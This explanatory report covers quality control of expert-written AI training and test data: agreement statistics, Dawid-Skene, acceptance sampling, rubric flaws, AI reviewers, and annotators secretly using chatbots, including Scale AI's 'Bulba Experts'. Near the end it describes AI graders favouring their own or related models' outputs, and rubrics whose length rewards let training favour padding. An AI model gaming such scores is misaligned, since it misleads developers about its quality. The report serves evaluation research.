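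Published scales differ on whether a kappa of 0.53 is good enough. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) collected several in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* and pointed out that the boundaries are arbitrary. One scale would class 0.53 as "moderate" and another as "fair to good", while a third treats only values above 0.8 as reliable. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.38 to 0.69 from 200 answers.

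Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every item. Contractors come and go, so an answer may have grades from any two or three of the 40 people on the project. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice in that case. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and it can count large differences more heavily than small ones. This is useful for rubric scores, where 7 versus 8 is a much smaller disagreement than 0 versus 10. For the 200 answers in the table, alpha is also about 0.53.

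Both statistics can be misleading when one label is rare. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), pairs of readers recorded what research papers disclosed about their annotators. The readers agreed 88.7 percent of the time on whether a paper gave the annotators' country of origin, but alpha was −0.05. Hardly any papers did, so two people who always answered "no" would have agreed more often. A chemistry project in which only two answers in 100 are unacceptable would have the same problem, and the developer would do better to review each rejected answer.

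Neither correction for chance reveals a shared mistake, such as the pH of 6.96 in the acid problem. Klie and colleagues therefore consider agreement necessary but not sufficient for good labels, and they also recommend manual inspection. They cite a review of earlier studies in which more intensive training raised agreement. Training could do this by making people more accurate or by teaching them all the trainer's errors, so a rise in kappa after a training week doesn't show that accuracy improved. A rise in scores on well-made gold items is evidence that it did.

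### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful chemist and a careless one the same weight. Gold items could show which is which, but in 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it from the labels alone. It works as follows:

1. Guess the correct label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate an error table for each annotator, which shows how often that person accepts acceptable answers and how often they accept unacceptable ones. Also estimate the share of all answers that are acceptable.
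3. Use the tables to re-estimate the labels. For each possible label, take its overall share and multiply it by the probability that each annotator would have given the judgement they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that 80 percent of answers are acceptable and that Ana, a strict grader, rejects 90 percent of unacceptable answers and 2 percent of acceptable ones. Ben and Carl are lenient. They each accept 98 percent of acceptable answers and 60 percent of unacceptable ones. Ana now rejects an answer that Ben and Carl accept. The calculation for step 3 is:

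- acceptable: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.015
- unacceptable: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.065

The probability that the answer is unacceptable is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.015), or about 81 percent. A majority vote would have accepted the answer, but Ana's rejection is stronger evidence than the others' approval because she rarely rejects good answers and they often accept bad ones.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and probably have different systematic biases. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) supports this. With three labels per item from a mix of expert and mediocre annotators, the method recovered 88.7 percent of the true labels, compared with 85.4 percent for majority voting. The gap was larger when annotators' error rates depended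 on the true label, as with Ben and Carl. In that case the method recovered 88.1 percent and majority voting 79.4 percent.

However, simulated annotators may not share mistakes the way real people do. The multiplication in step 3 assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If Ben and Carl learned the same wrong chemistry, the first guess will match their answer, and step 2 will attribute the errors to Ana. Repeating the steps can then raise the probability the method assigns to the wrong answer. In Kohli's main experiment with nine AI judges, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote. In another experiment, it beat the majority vote by less than one percentage point.

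The method also needs many labels from each person, so it suits a small, steady team rather well, even though it became popular with large crowds. If three people grade each of the 1,000 answers and a fifth of the answers are unacceptable, each of 40 contractors sees only about 15 unacceptable ones. The standard error on the figure of 60 percent for someone like Ben is then about 13 points. With ten employees, each sees about 60 unacceptable answers, and the standard error is about 6 points.

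A later variant, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, 2013), accounts for annotators who answer without really doing the task, which makes it useful for finding spammers. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, asked crowd workers to infer from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. They collected five judgements per tweet and calculated a MACE score for each worker. For each batch, they removed everything by the worker with the lowest score and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. They then used MACE to weight the remaining judgements and produce the final human labels. They also discarded about 30 percent of the judgements because they failed basic checks or looked like random clicking. After all the filtering, an average of 2.5 of the five judgements per tweet remained.

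The final average alpha was 0.68, which is weaker evidence of quality than it seems because the researchers kept removing people until agreement was high enough. They could have removed a worker who was right when the others were wrong. Yu and colleagues also had a group of AI models label the tweets. The human and AI labels matched on only 36 percent of them, so at least one of the two must have been wrong on most tweets, even though the people had reached an alpha that the researchers considered substantial. In an expert project, it would be safer to have someone read a low-scoring chemist's work before removing it.

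### Acceptance sampling

A developer that receives 1,000 finished problems may only want to know whether to accept the delivery, not how accurate each chemist was. It can decide by acceptance sampling, a method the US military originally used to check equipment it had bought. The developer inspects a random sample and rejects the whole batch if too many items in the sample are faulty.

The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If a share p of the problems is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen problems are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a developer checks 100 problems and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of the batch is wrong. To lower that limit to 1 percent, it would need to check about 300 problems and find no errors, or about 260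 if the batch has only 1,000.

Rejecting a batch for any error in the sample would be harsh on the vendor. If 1 percent of the 1,000 problems are wrong, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 65 percent of the time. Most sampling plans therefore allow a few errors. In a strict plan from *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024), the inspector checks 428 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. Under this plan, a batch with 1 percent errors has at least a 99 percent chance of passing, and one with 3 percent errors has at most a 10 percent chance.

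An inspector can often stop before checking all 428 items. In sequential sampling, the inspector checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the results are clear enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a well-known dataset of labelled names in news text, where 6.4 percent of the sentences contained errors. The strict plan took 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. Sequential sampling saves fewer checks when the true error rate is close to the limit.

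Measuring the error rate takes more work than deciding whether to accept the batch. If the true error rate is 5 percent, their analysis gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way with 100 items and 2.75 with 200. A vendor that checks 100 items and advertises "95 percent accuracy" might be delivering anything from 91 to 99 percent.

All these calculations are valid only if the inspector recognises every error. If the inspector misses half of them, finding no errors in 100 problems puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 6 percent instead of 3. TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations in text, suggests that missed errors can matter a great deal. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong, but later researchers checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9 percent were. Allowing for chance, the first estimate implies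 a true rate between roughly 4 and 10 percent, so the sample size can't explain most of the gap, although Klie and colleagues use the case in their 2023 audit to argue for larger samples. The two groups of inspectors probably applied different standards, or the first group missed many errors.

### What these checks cost with experts

These methods became popular for work that takes seconds. Large annotation projects usually collect about three labels per item, according to Eckman and colleagues. That is affordable when the task is marking tweets as offensive, but each chemistry problem takes four hours. Having two more chemists solve each of the 1,000 problems independently would add 8,000 hours to the 4,000 already spent. At $60 an hour, the middle of the range that xAI advertises for chemists, the extra work would cost $480,000.

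Grading takes less time. If it takes half an hour to grade one model answer (an invented figure), grading each of the 1,000 answers three times would take 1,500 hours instead of 500. This is a reason to use repeated labels for grading and to check the problems themselves by sampling. But if an inspector needs four hours to solve each problem, checking the 428 items in the strict plan would take 1,712 hours, or more than four weeks for a team of ten.

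Many projects settle for one label per item. Klie and colleagues write in their paper on sampling that this saves money and that qualified annotators are hard to recruit. Some projects have a second person label a small subset to measure agreement. This can show that the instructions are unclear, but it can't correct mistakes in the items that only one person saw.

A sample of 100 inspections also reveals little about individuals. If the developer spreads them evenly over 40 contractors, it checks two or three problems from each. Even if a contractor gets three out of three correct, their error rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With ten employees, the developer checks ten problems from each, and if all ten are correct, the upper limit falls to 26 percent. Employees who stay for the next order add to their records, so the developer gradually learns whose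 work needs less checking. It could learn the same about returning contractors if the network keeps the results and shares them.

Academic researchers face similar costs. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time recording the details of 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers, or almost €88 per task. At least two people read each paper and discussed any disagreements, and a third person decided if necessary. The researchers used this set to test AI models on the same job, then had the best model process a much larger collection for €8,300, or about €3 per task. Developers can similarly have their most expensive experts build a reliable test set and use cheaper graders for the rest, as long as they check that the cheaper graders do well on the test set.

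### What published papers disclose

The larger collection covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 in major conferences and journals in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that most of the papers described who did the work but not how those people prepared for it. Papers reported recruitment for 90.4 percent of tasks and expertise for 86.5 percent, but they mentioned training for only 18.7 percent and provided usable annotation guidelines for 34.1 percent. Many also left out how they resolved disagreements and how high agreement was.

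A reader can therefore often learn that "experts" labelled a dataset, but not whether anyone explained the task to them. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, then improved more slowly after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than papers that created a dataset, even though these evaluations often support a paper's main claims.

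The figures are approximate because an AI model extracted them. On the 72 carefully checked tasks, the model matched the final human labels 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human readers had agreed with each other. It matched only 53 percent of the time on level of expertise, one of the hardest categories, and 87.5 percent of the time on training, so the 86.5 percent figure for expertise is less certain than the figure for training. Some checks may also have taken place without being reported. The researchers found the papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so they warn that their figures may be too favourable.

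The earlier audit by Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. It found a very similar figure for training, 18 percent of the papers with human annotators. About half of these papers reported agreement between annotators, 18 percent estimated an error rate, and 9 percent used gold items. Only two used Dawid-Skene, and one used MACE to remove spammers. Researchers who estimated an error rate inspected a median of 200 items, and none gave a statistical reason for their sample size.

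## Reviewing work that has no answer key

Gold items work because somebody already knows the answer. But when a chemist writes a new problem, the only answer is the chemist's own, and the reviewer may know less about that area of chemistry than the chemist does.

Reading the author's solution is the cheapest kind of review and probably the weakest. If an author uses the shortcut in the acid problem and reports a pH of 6.96, a reader may well approve the solution because each line follows from the one before. The same reader, given only the question, would at least have a chance of reaching the correct answer, 6.98. Developers and vendors therefore use four stronger methods, often together: having someone else solve the problem from scratch, passing the item through several reviewers, running checks on a computer, and using an AI model to look for faults.

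### Solving the problem again

In independent re-solving, a second expert answers the question without seeing the reference answer, and someone compares the two answers. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical problems have wrong reference answers, that the second chemists are right 80 percent of the time, and that when both people are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. The two answers then match on 722 problems, and only 2 of those have a wrong reference answer. They differ on 278, but in 180 of those the author was right and the second chemist was wrong.

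A match is therefore good evidence that the reference answer is right, while a mismatch mostly means that someone has to investigate. Throwing out every disputed problem would waste 180 good ones. The method also depends on the two chemists making different mistakes. If 50 of the 100 wrong answers came from a shortcut that the second chemists also use, 51 wrong answers would pass instead of 2.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a well-known example from 2023. It has little use left as a test of leading models. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top score on its most selective part had reached 95.45 percent by September 2026, and Epoch AI calls the test clearly saturated. The way its creators checked the questions is still instructive. David Rein, its lead author, explained it in a post on an NYU blog:

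1. A specialist writes a question, which takes about 30 minutes.
2. A second expert in the field answers it and comments, and the writer can revise the question once.
3. Another expert answers the question.
4. Three skilled people from outside the field try to answer it, to show whether it is hard for non-specialists.

Rein puts each expert check at about 15 minutes and each non-expert attempt at about 20. Writing takes only a quarter of the two hours each question needs in total. At almost $100 an hour, each question cost roughly $200, and the whole project cost about $120,000, not including Rein's salary. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly because GPQA offered them large bonuses for correct answers. The bonuses matter because a non-expert's failure is evidence about the question only if that person really tried.

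The experts chose the writer's answer 65 percent of the time. The non-experts, who had web access, chose it 34 percent of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Rein's team read the experts' explanations and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' figure to 74 percent, so up to 26 percent of the questions might be faulty.

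The team put a question in the Diamond set only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. The 65 percent figure describes the whole collection before this selection, though other pages often quote it next to the 198 Diamond questions. Rein expects that a few Diamond questions are still wrong.

Faults in one physics question survived review by two experts. The first answered it incorrectly, blamed carelessness and praised the question. The second pointed out that its wording was incorrect, but the only round of revision was already over. The question also contained a wrong formula, though a physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was still recognisable. So two experts can agree with the author about a faulty question because they can tell what the author meant.

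Vendors often can't re-solve every problem when each one takes hours. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor checked a sample of its 480-task test of AI agents in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The company drew 256 experts from its own network, with an average of 12.9 years' experience. After several rounds of review, experts carried out 96 tasks from scratch, none of which they had written or reviewed themselves. They found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or descriptive data in 10 percent of the 96.

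The 96 tasks took an average of 1.37 hours each, about 132 hours in total. Repeating all 480 would have taken about 660 hours. Mercor applied the lessons from the 96 to the other 384 tasks. This helps with recurring faults, such as a badly worded instruction, but a one-time arithmetic error in one of the 384 would probably remain.

### Several reviewers and a final judge

Patwardhan and colleagues report that each of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, went through at least three human reviews and an average of five. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether the task was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it with the material supplied. A third reviewer sent the author comments until the task was good enough.

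A generalist reviewer who knows less than the author can still notice a missing file or an ambiguous request, but it takes a specialist to catch a wrong tax treatment. More rounds of review help only if later reviewers can see what earlier ones missed. For example, if three reviewers each independently caught half of 100 chemistry errors, about 13 would remain, but all 100 would remain if none of the reviewers knew the relevant chemistry.

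At first, OpenAI's researchers read every task to find the best authors, whom they trained and promoted to reviewer. The most skilled became lead reviewers and chose more reviewers, while the researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved. This teaches a large group of outside experts to apply one standard, but they will also miss anything the standard misses.

A second reading of rubrics can produce many corrections. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about 12 for every 100 criteria. Some of these may have been matters of taste. A separate review pass followed.

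Experts also disagree about what a rubric should contain in the first place. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote rubrics independently for the same questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Someone has to settle such differences, and projects do this in several ways:

- For *RubricBench* (2026), two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the versions, keeping only criteria on which there was consensus.
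- *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) had three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion and kept those with at least two votes.
- Physicians working on *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online medical consultations in China, revised AI-drafted rubrics until they had no more changes to make.

Consensus removes personal preferences, but it can also remove a criterion that only the best expert thought of. In the acid problem, two chemists might vote to delete a criterion about how the acid affects the water's own ions because it seems fussy, and answers that take the shortcut would then pass. It would be safer to let the third chemist explain the criterion before anyone votes.

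Handshake's *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed approach. Handshake worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on a benchmark of 100 tasks, averaging 150 criteria each. Reviewers had to pass extra assessments and training, and several bankers agreed on each rubric. Bankers also rechecked every criterion with the highest weight to confirm that failing it would make the work unacceptable to a client. This is a sensible use of expensive time, since a mistake in a ten-point criterion distorts the score ten times as much as a mistake in a one-point criterion.

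Handshake's bankers criticised other benchmarks, including Mercor's, for incomplete rubrics. The two companies are competitors, but Mercor itself reports an average of only 2.93 criteria per banking task. Mercor deliberately includes only essential criteria, and a single correct figure may depend on dozens of earlier steps. Still, a rubric that short may pass work that no banker would send. Handshake's longer rubrics contain about 15,000 criteria across the benchmark, and each could contain a mistake.

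Comparable accounts are hard to find for problems that a developer's own employees wrote. xAI's job listings don't include the number of errors its tutors find in their checks. GDPval is a partial substitute. Outside experts wrote its tasks, but OpenAI's staff closely supervised the review.

### How physicians wrote and tested HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. According to the National Law Review, 262 physicians from 26 specialties, with experience in 60 countries, helped define the criteria and write the rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, with negative totals counted as zero.

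In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant. In one example, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is getting worse after treatment for a joint bleed. The assistant recommended fluids (+7) but didn't give a specific dose of the clotting treatment (0 out of 8) or say at the start to call for help (0 out of 10). It also lost 10 points under a fourth criterion for not directing the user to emergency help. The answer earned −3 of 25 points on these criteria, so it scored zero. Leaving out the call for help made a difference of 20 points. The physicians who wrote the criteria may have wanted that for a patient who could die, but it would be a fault if two of them had each added a criterion without noticing the overlap.

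HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, and OpenAI says at least two physicians validated this part of the benchmark. Most of the other criteria apply to only one conversation each. Such single-conversation criteria made up 85 percent of those used when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI answers to medical questions with HealthBench rubrics. The physician grades that OpenAI published for testing its automated grader cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so there is much less evidence about how consistently physicians would apply the rest.

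In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. Even on the shared criteria, the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

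Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A manager would therefore gain more from writing clearer questions than from replacing strict reviewers. But neither would solve the problem, because even missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and the researchers could not predict it well from anything they measured.

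### What can go wrong in a rubric

The rubric for the acid problem gave four points for noticing that the water contributes ions, three for an equation that includes both sources of ions, and three for the final value. The table compares a short, correct answer with a long answer that uses the shortcut and gives 6.96.

| Version of the rubric | Short answer, pH 6.98 | Long answer, pH 6.96 |
|---|---|---|
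| Original | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| No criterion for the final value | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Three extra points for a "full explanation" | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Wrong fact: final value must be 6.95 to 6.97 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If the rubric is missing a criterion, it can't distinguish the two answers. If it rewards length, the wrong answer regains the points lost for its mistake by being longer, and training on this score rewards padding. A wrong fact in the rubric is the most harmful flaw, because training then favours the incorrect method.

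The original also has a flaw. The shortcut earns seven points because its equation includes both sources, even though it leaves out how they affect each other. A reviewer could reword that criterion to require an equation that accounts for this effect, which would reduce the long answer to four points. But the criterion shouldn't require the quadratic formula, since someone who finds the value by trial and error is also right. *Rubricon* (2026), which uses AI to write and refine rubrics, has a similar rule that a criterion should reward what makes the answer right rather than a particular derivation.

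Another common fault is bundling several requirements into one criterion. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how this affects scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They split bundled criteria into separate items, divided the points equally, and had the same AI grader mark the same answers again. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of" several things lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations, because an answer that did one thing no longer got full marks. Splitting criteria that required "all of" them raised scores by 19 points, because partial answers got some credit.

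The ranking of the six models they compared didn't change. A developer that only wants to rank models might tolerate bundled criteria, but one that trains on the scores would reward different behaviour. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may also have had good reason to accept any one of several actions.

Missing criteria are harder to prevent because the rubric's author has to foresee the mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took AI answers to medical questions, planted one error in each and graded both versions with the benchmarks' own rubrics. The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 60 percent of the time on HealthBench, when chance would give 50 percent. The rate was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

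In a separate check, 12 clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs and concluded in 80 percent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians agreed were serious and that rubrics were worst at catching. A rubric can award points for the right drug, but it can't list every wrong dose an answer might give. Likewise, a chemistry answer could earn all ten points for the acid problem even if it added dangerous advice about diluting concentrated acid.

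### Checks that a computer can run

A program can catch some mistakes without an expert reviewer. For the acid problem, it can put the final answer back into the equation h = C + K/h and check that both sides match. They match for h = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. With the shortcut's answer of 1.10 × 10⁻⁷, the right side comes to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, so the program rejects it. But this check works only if someone gives the program the correct equation. An author who believes in the shortcut would supply h = C + 10⁻⁷, and the wrong answer would pass.

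Programs can also check a rubric's form. *FinProBench* (2026), a set of financial tasks, requires each criterion to have a definite scoring rule and overlap little with the others. Its rubrics then have to distinguish good work from deliberately worsened versions. For the acid problem, that comparison would reveal the missing criterion and the reward for length, since the right and wrong answers tie. A simpler test is to check whether the reference answer gets full marks, as Vidgen and colleagues did for all 480 of theirs. Neither test would reliably catch the wrong fact. If the author's reference answer and the rubric both give 6.96, the answer gets full marks.

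### AI as a reviewer

AI models can do parts of all these jobs. OpenAI used them on GDPval to flag tasks that seemed too simple or had no files attached, but told the experts to treat the models' comments as suggestions. *Rubricon* describes a system that looks for problems in a deliberately flawed answer and adds a criterion for each relevant problem the rubric doesn't already penalise.

Re-solving problems with a model works badly for stumpers, the problems that a current model fails at, even though the best models now agree with over 95 percent of GPQA's Diamond answers. Suppose chemists write 1,000 problems, the reference answer is wrong in 50, and the model is right 90 percent of the time. Of the 950 problems with correct reference answers, the model fails 95. Nearly all of the other 50 also count as failures, because the model's answer doesn't match the wrong reference answer. If the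 vendor delivers only the problems that the model fails, about 50 of 145, or one in three, have a wrong reference answer, up from one in twenty in the original set. The model disagrees with the reference answer on every delivered problem, so a person, or at least a different model, has to solve them again to find the errors.

When many models have already attempted the same questions, the pattern of their answers can help identify flawed questions. The Stanford AI Lab used statistics on these patterns to flag suspicious questions, and had an AI model review them before people did. Experts found that up to 84 percent of the flagged questions were flawed. The method makes good use of experts' time, but this figure doesn't show how many flawed questions it missed.

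False alarms can use up much of the time that automated checking saves. Farrow and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker that searched the web for evidence about each claim in an answer. It flagged about 78 percent of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55 percent of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. If all of those flags were false alarms and the checker performed the same way on 1,000 chemistry problems, 100 of them wrong, it would flag more than 570. Chemists would still have to re-solve more than half of the order, and 22 errors would get through.

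AI reviewers seem less reliable at judging a rubric than at applying one. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for faults in the HealthBench Professional rubrics. The models classed between 11 and 30 percent of criteria as bundled, depending on the model, and they rarely agreed on which criteria had a given fault. They agreed much more when deciding whether an answer met a criterion. Bad AI-written rubrics can also make a model's judgments less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, picked the better of two answers 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent with a carelessly generated one.

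Letting models discuss their disagreements doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), panels of three models labeled expert texts in finance, law and biomedicine. After two rounds of discussion, the panels agreed almost completely and were more accurate than before, but they still sometimes abandoned a correct answer that one member had given at the start. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Newer models may behave differently.

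For grading, developers usually compare an AI grader with human experts and use the agreement between experts as the standard.

| Dataset | What graders decide | Agreement between experts | Agreement of AI with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a shared criterion | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| BankerToolBench | Whether files meet a criterion | 84.6% | 88.2% |
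| APEX-Agents | Whether the output meets an essential criterion | – | 98.5% |

The differences probably reflect the questions more than the graders. It is easier to check whether a message states the right price-to-earnings ratio than to judge whether a doctor's advice is suitably cautious. The HealthBench result is at least repeatable, since *Does the Citation Matter?* found nearly the same accuracy for the same AI grader. GDPval's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when judging strong OpenAI models, which is a reason not to use a model to grade others from the same developer. High agreement also doesn't show that the rubric is right, because a perfect grader would give the shortcut ten out of ten if the rubric contained the wrong fact.

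### Who pays the reviewer

A vendor pays its reviewers and also wants to deliver the work they review. Sending back a problem that took four hours at $60 an hour puts $240 of work in question and delays the delivery. This can influence even an honest reviewer, because many rubric decisions are close and approving is quicker than arguing. If the author and reviewer are contractors on the same project, the author may review the reviewer's work next week. The vendor does have a reason to be strict, since a developer that finds many errors may stop buying, but that risk falls more on the company than on a contractor who expects to leave in a month.

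A developer's own reviewers don't lose a sale when they reject work, but they may share the same assumptions, especially if the person who wrote the instructions also decides whether the rubrics follow them. If the instructions ask for thorough answers, the whole team may approve a rubric that gives three points for a "full explanation" without noticing that it rewards length. An outsider who sees only the problem is more likely to question those points.

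Bonuses can make reviewers try harder, as with GPQA's non-experts, but they can also reward the wrong behavior. A reviewer who earns a bonus for matching the reference answer does best by guessing what the author meant, even if the question is wrong. Paying for each fault reported encourages trivial complaints. Paying only for faults that a third expert confirms would avoid both problems, but would take up that expert's time.

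The developer can also plant faults to estimate how many a reviewer misses. Suppose it adds 20 problems with known faults to the order, and the reviewer finds 12 of them and 30 real faults elsewhere. The reviewer seems to catch 60 percent of faults, so the order probably contained about 50 real ones, of which 20 remain. With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 83. The estimate will also be too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, so it is best to plant mistakes that chemists made in earlier orders.

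## Undeclared use of AI and other false work

Planted mistakes show whether a reviewer can recognise wrong chemistry, but not whether a chemist or a chatbot wrote a correct solution. This matters to the developer partly because, if a chatbot wrote it, the developer has paid $240 for a problem with text it could have generated itself for very little.

The more serious reason is that models share many of their mistakes, and not only on legal questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

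Suppose an annotator secretly uses a chatbot to write the reference answers for 100 test problems, and 10 of those answers are wrong. The developer then tests two models on the problems. When a model and the chatbot are both wrong, the model gives the same answer as the chatbot about 60 percent of the time. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
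| Problems it really gets right | 80 | 95 |
| Correct answers that match the reference | 78 | 88 |
| Wrong answers that match the reference | 5 | 2 |
| Score | 83 | 90 |

The real gap of 15 points shrinks to 7. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they also found that less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same company as the grading model, and more accurate ones scored too low.

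Repeated grading also becomes less useful when graders secretly use chatbots, because different models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. By the formula for correlated votes, three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent votes. If each of them secretly asks a different chatbot, they may count as only 1.2.

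An AI reviewer may even prefer the false work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that, compared with human experts, models gave higher scores to their own feedback and lower scores to teaching assistants' feedback. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar risk in training, where a model can score too high because its grader is related to the model that generated its training data.

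### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on a Scale AI programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to use experts in various fields to train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described a flood of "spam", including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

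A former manager who oversaw the review of contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some used a VPN, which hides a person's location, to come back after being removed.

Scale instructed supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text. In other memos, it called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Excluding people by country was a poor substitute for checking individuals, because it shut out honest specialists and spammers could get around it with a VPN or a bought account.

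Scale replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The memos show that Scale was looking for spam, but the accounts of the programme give no figure for how much spam reached Google, so it isn't clear how well the safeguards worked.

Contractors can also submit false work without using AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who disliked the work and chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Gold items detect this quite well when someone does it all the time. If the pass mark is 17 out of 20, someone who chooses at random between two answers has about a 0.1 percent chance of passing. But someone who answers half the items correctly and guesses on the rest will be right 75 percent of the time, and has a 23 percent chance of passing.

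### How often annotators use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI, based on a small experiment in June 2023. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They also trained a program to distinguish human summaries written before ChatGPT existed from summaries by ChatGPT. The program classed 33 to 46 percent of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. In a follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific used AI for the same task.

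Newer figures vary much more. Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent of those on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure is compatible with anything from 2 to 19 percent. The Mechanical Turk figure includes people who said they had used AI, some of whom may have been clicking at random. The researchers had no way to confirm who had used it.

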